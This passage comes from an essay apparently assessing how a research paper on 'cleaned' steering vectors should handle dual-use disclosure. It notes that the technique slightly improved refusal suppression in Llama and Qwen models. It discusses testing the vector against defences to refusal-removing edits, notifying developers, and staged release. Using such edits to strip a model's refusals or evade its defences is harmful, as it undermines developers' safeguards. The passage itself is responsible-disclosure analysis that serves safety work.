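Azizi and colleagues' method removes a small, highly sensitive part of a steering vector. Publishing it seems right, because it improved several kinds of ordinary steering and made refusals more reliable, while its advantage in suppressing refusals was small enough to be due to chance.

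Azizi and colleagues could have reported the suppression result more clearly by stating in one sentence of the abstract that the cleaned vector suppressed refusals somewhat better on both models tested, but that the difference was uncertain. They could also have named this risk in their checklist. Testing more requests would have been worthwhile too, because it would have shown defenders whether the effect was real without giving attackers new instructions.

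Researchers could leave out settings that matter only for suppression and share them with reviewers in confidence. This would offer only modest protection, because the cleaning step is the same for every target and readers need it to reproduce the benign results. For the same reason, delaying the code would hinder benign users more than attackers, who already have an effective edit.

The most useful addition to the paper would have been a test on defended models. The defences against refusal-removing edits described earlier haven't been tested against the cleaned vector, so nobody knows whether it would get past them. Azizi and colleagues could apply the cleaned vector to a few defended models, compare it with the standard vector and publish only the overall success rates. They could also send the results to the developers of the Llama and Qwen models they tested, who could include the method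 in safety tests of future releases.

If the cleaned vector overcame a defence that stopped the standard one, a staged release would make more sense. The researchers could notify developers first and withhold the code and suppression settings while the developers tested their next models. They could still publish the overall result promptly, so that nobody relied on a defence that had failed.
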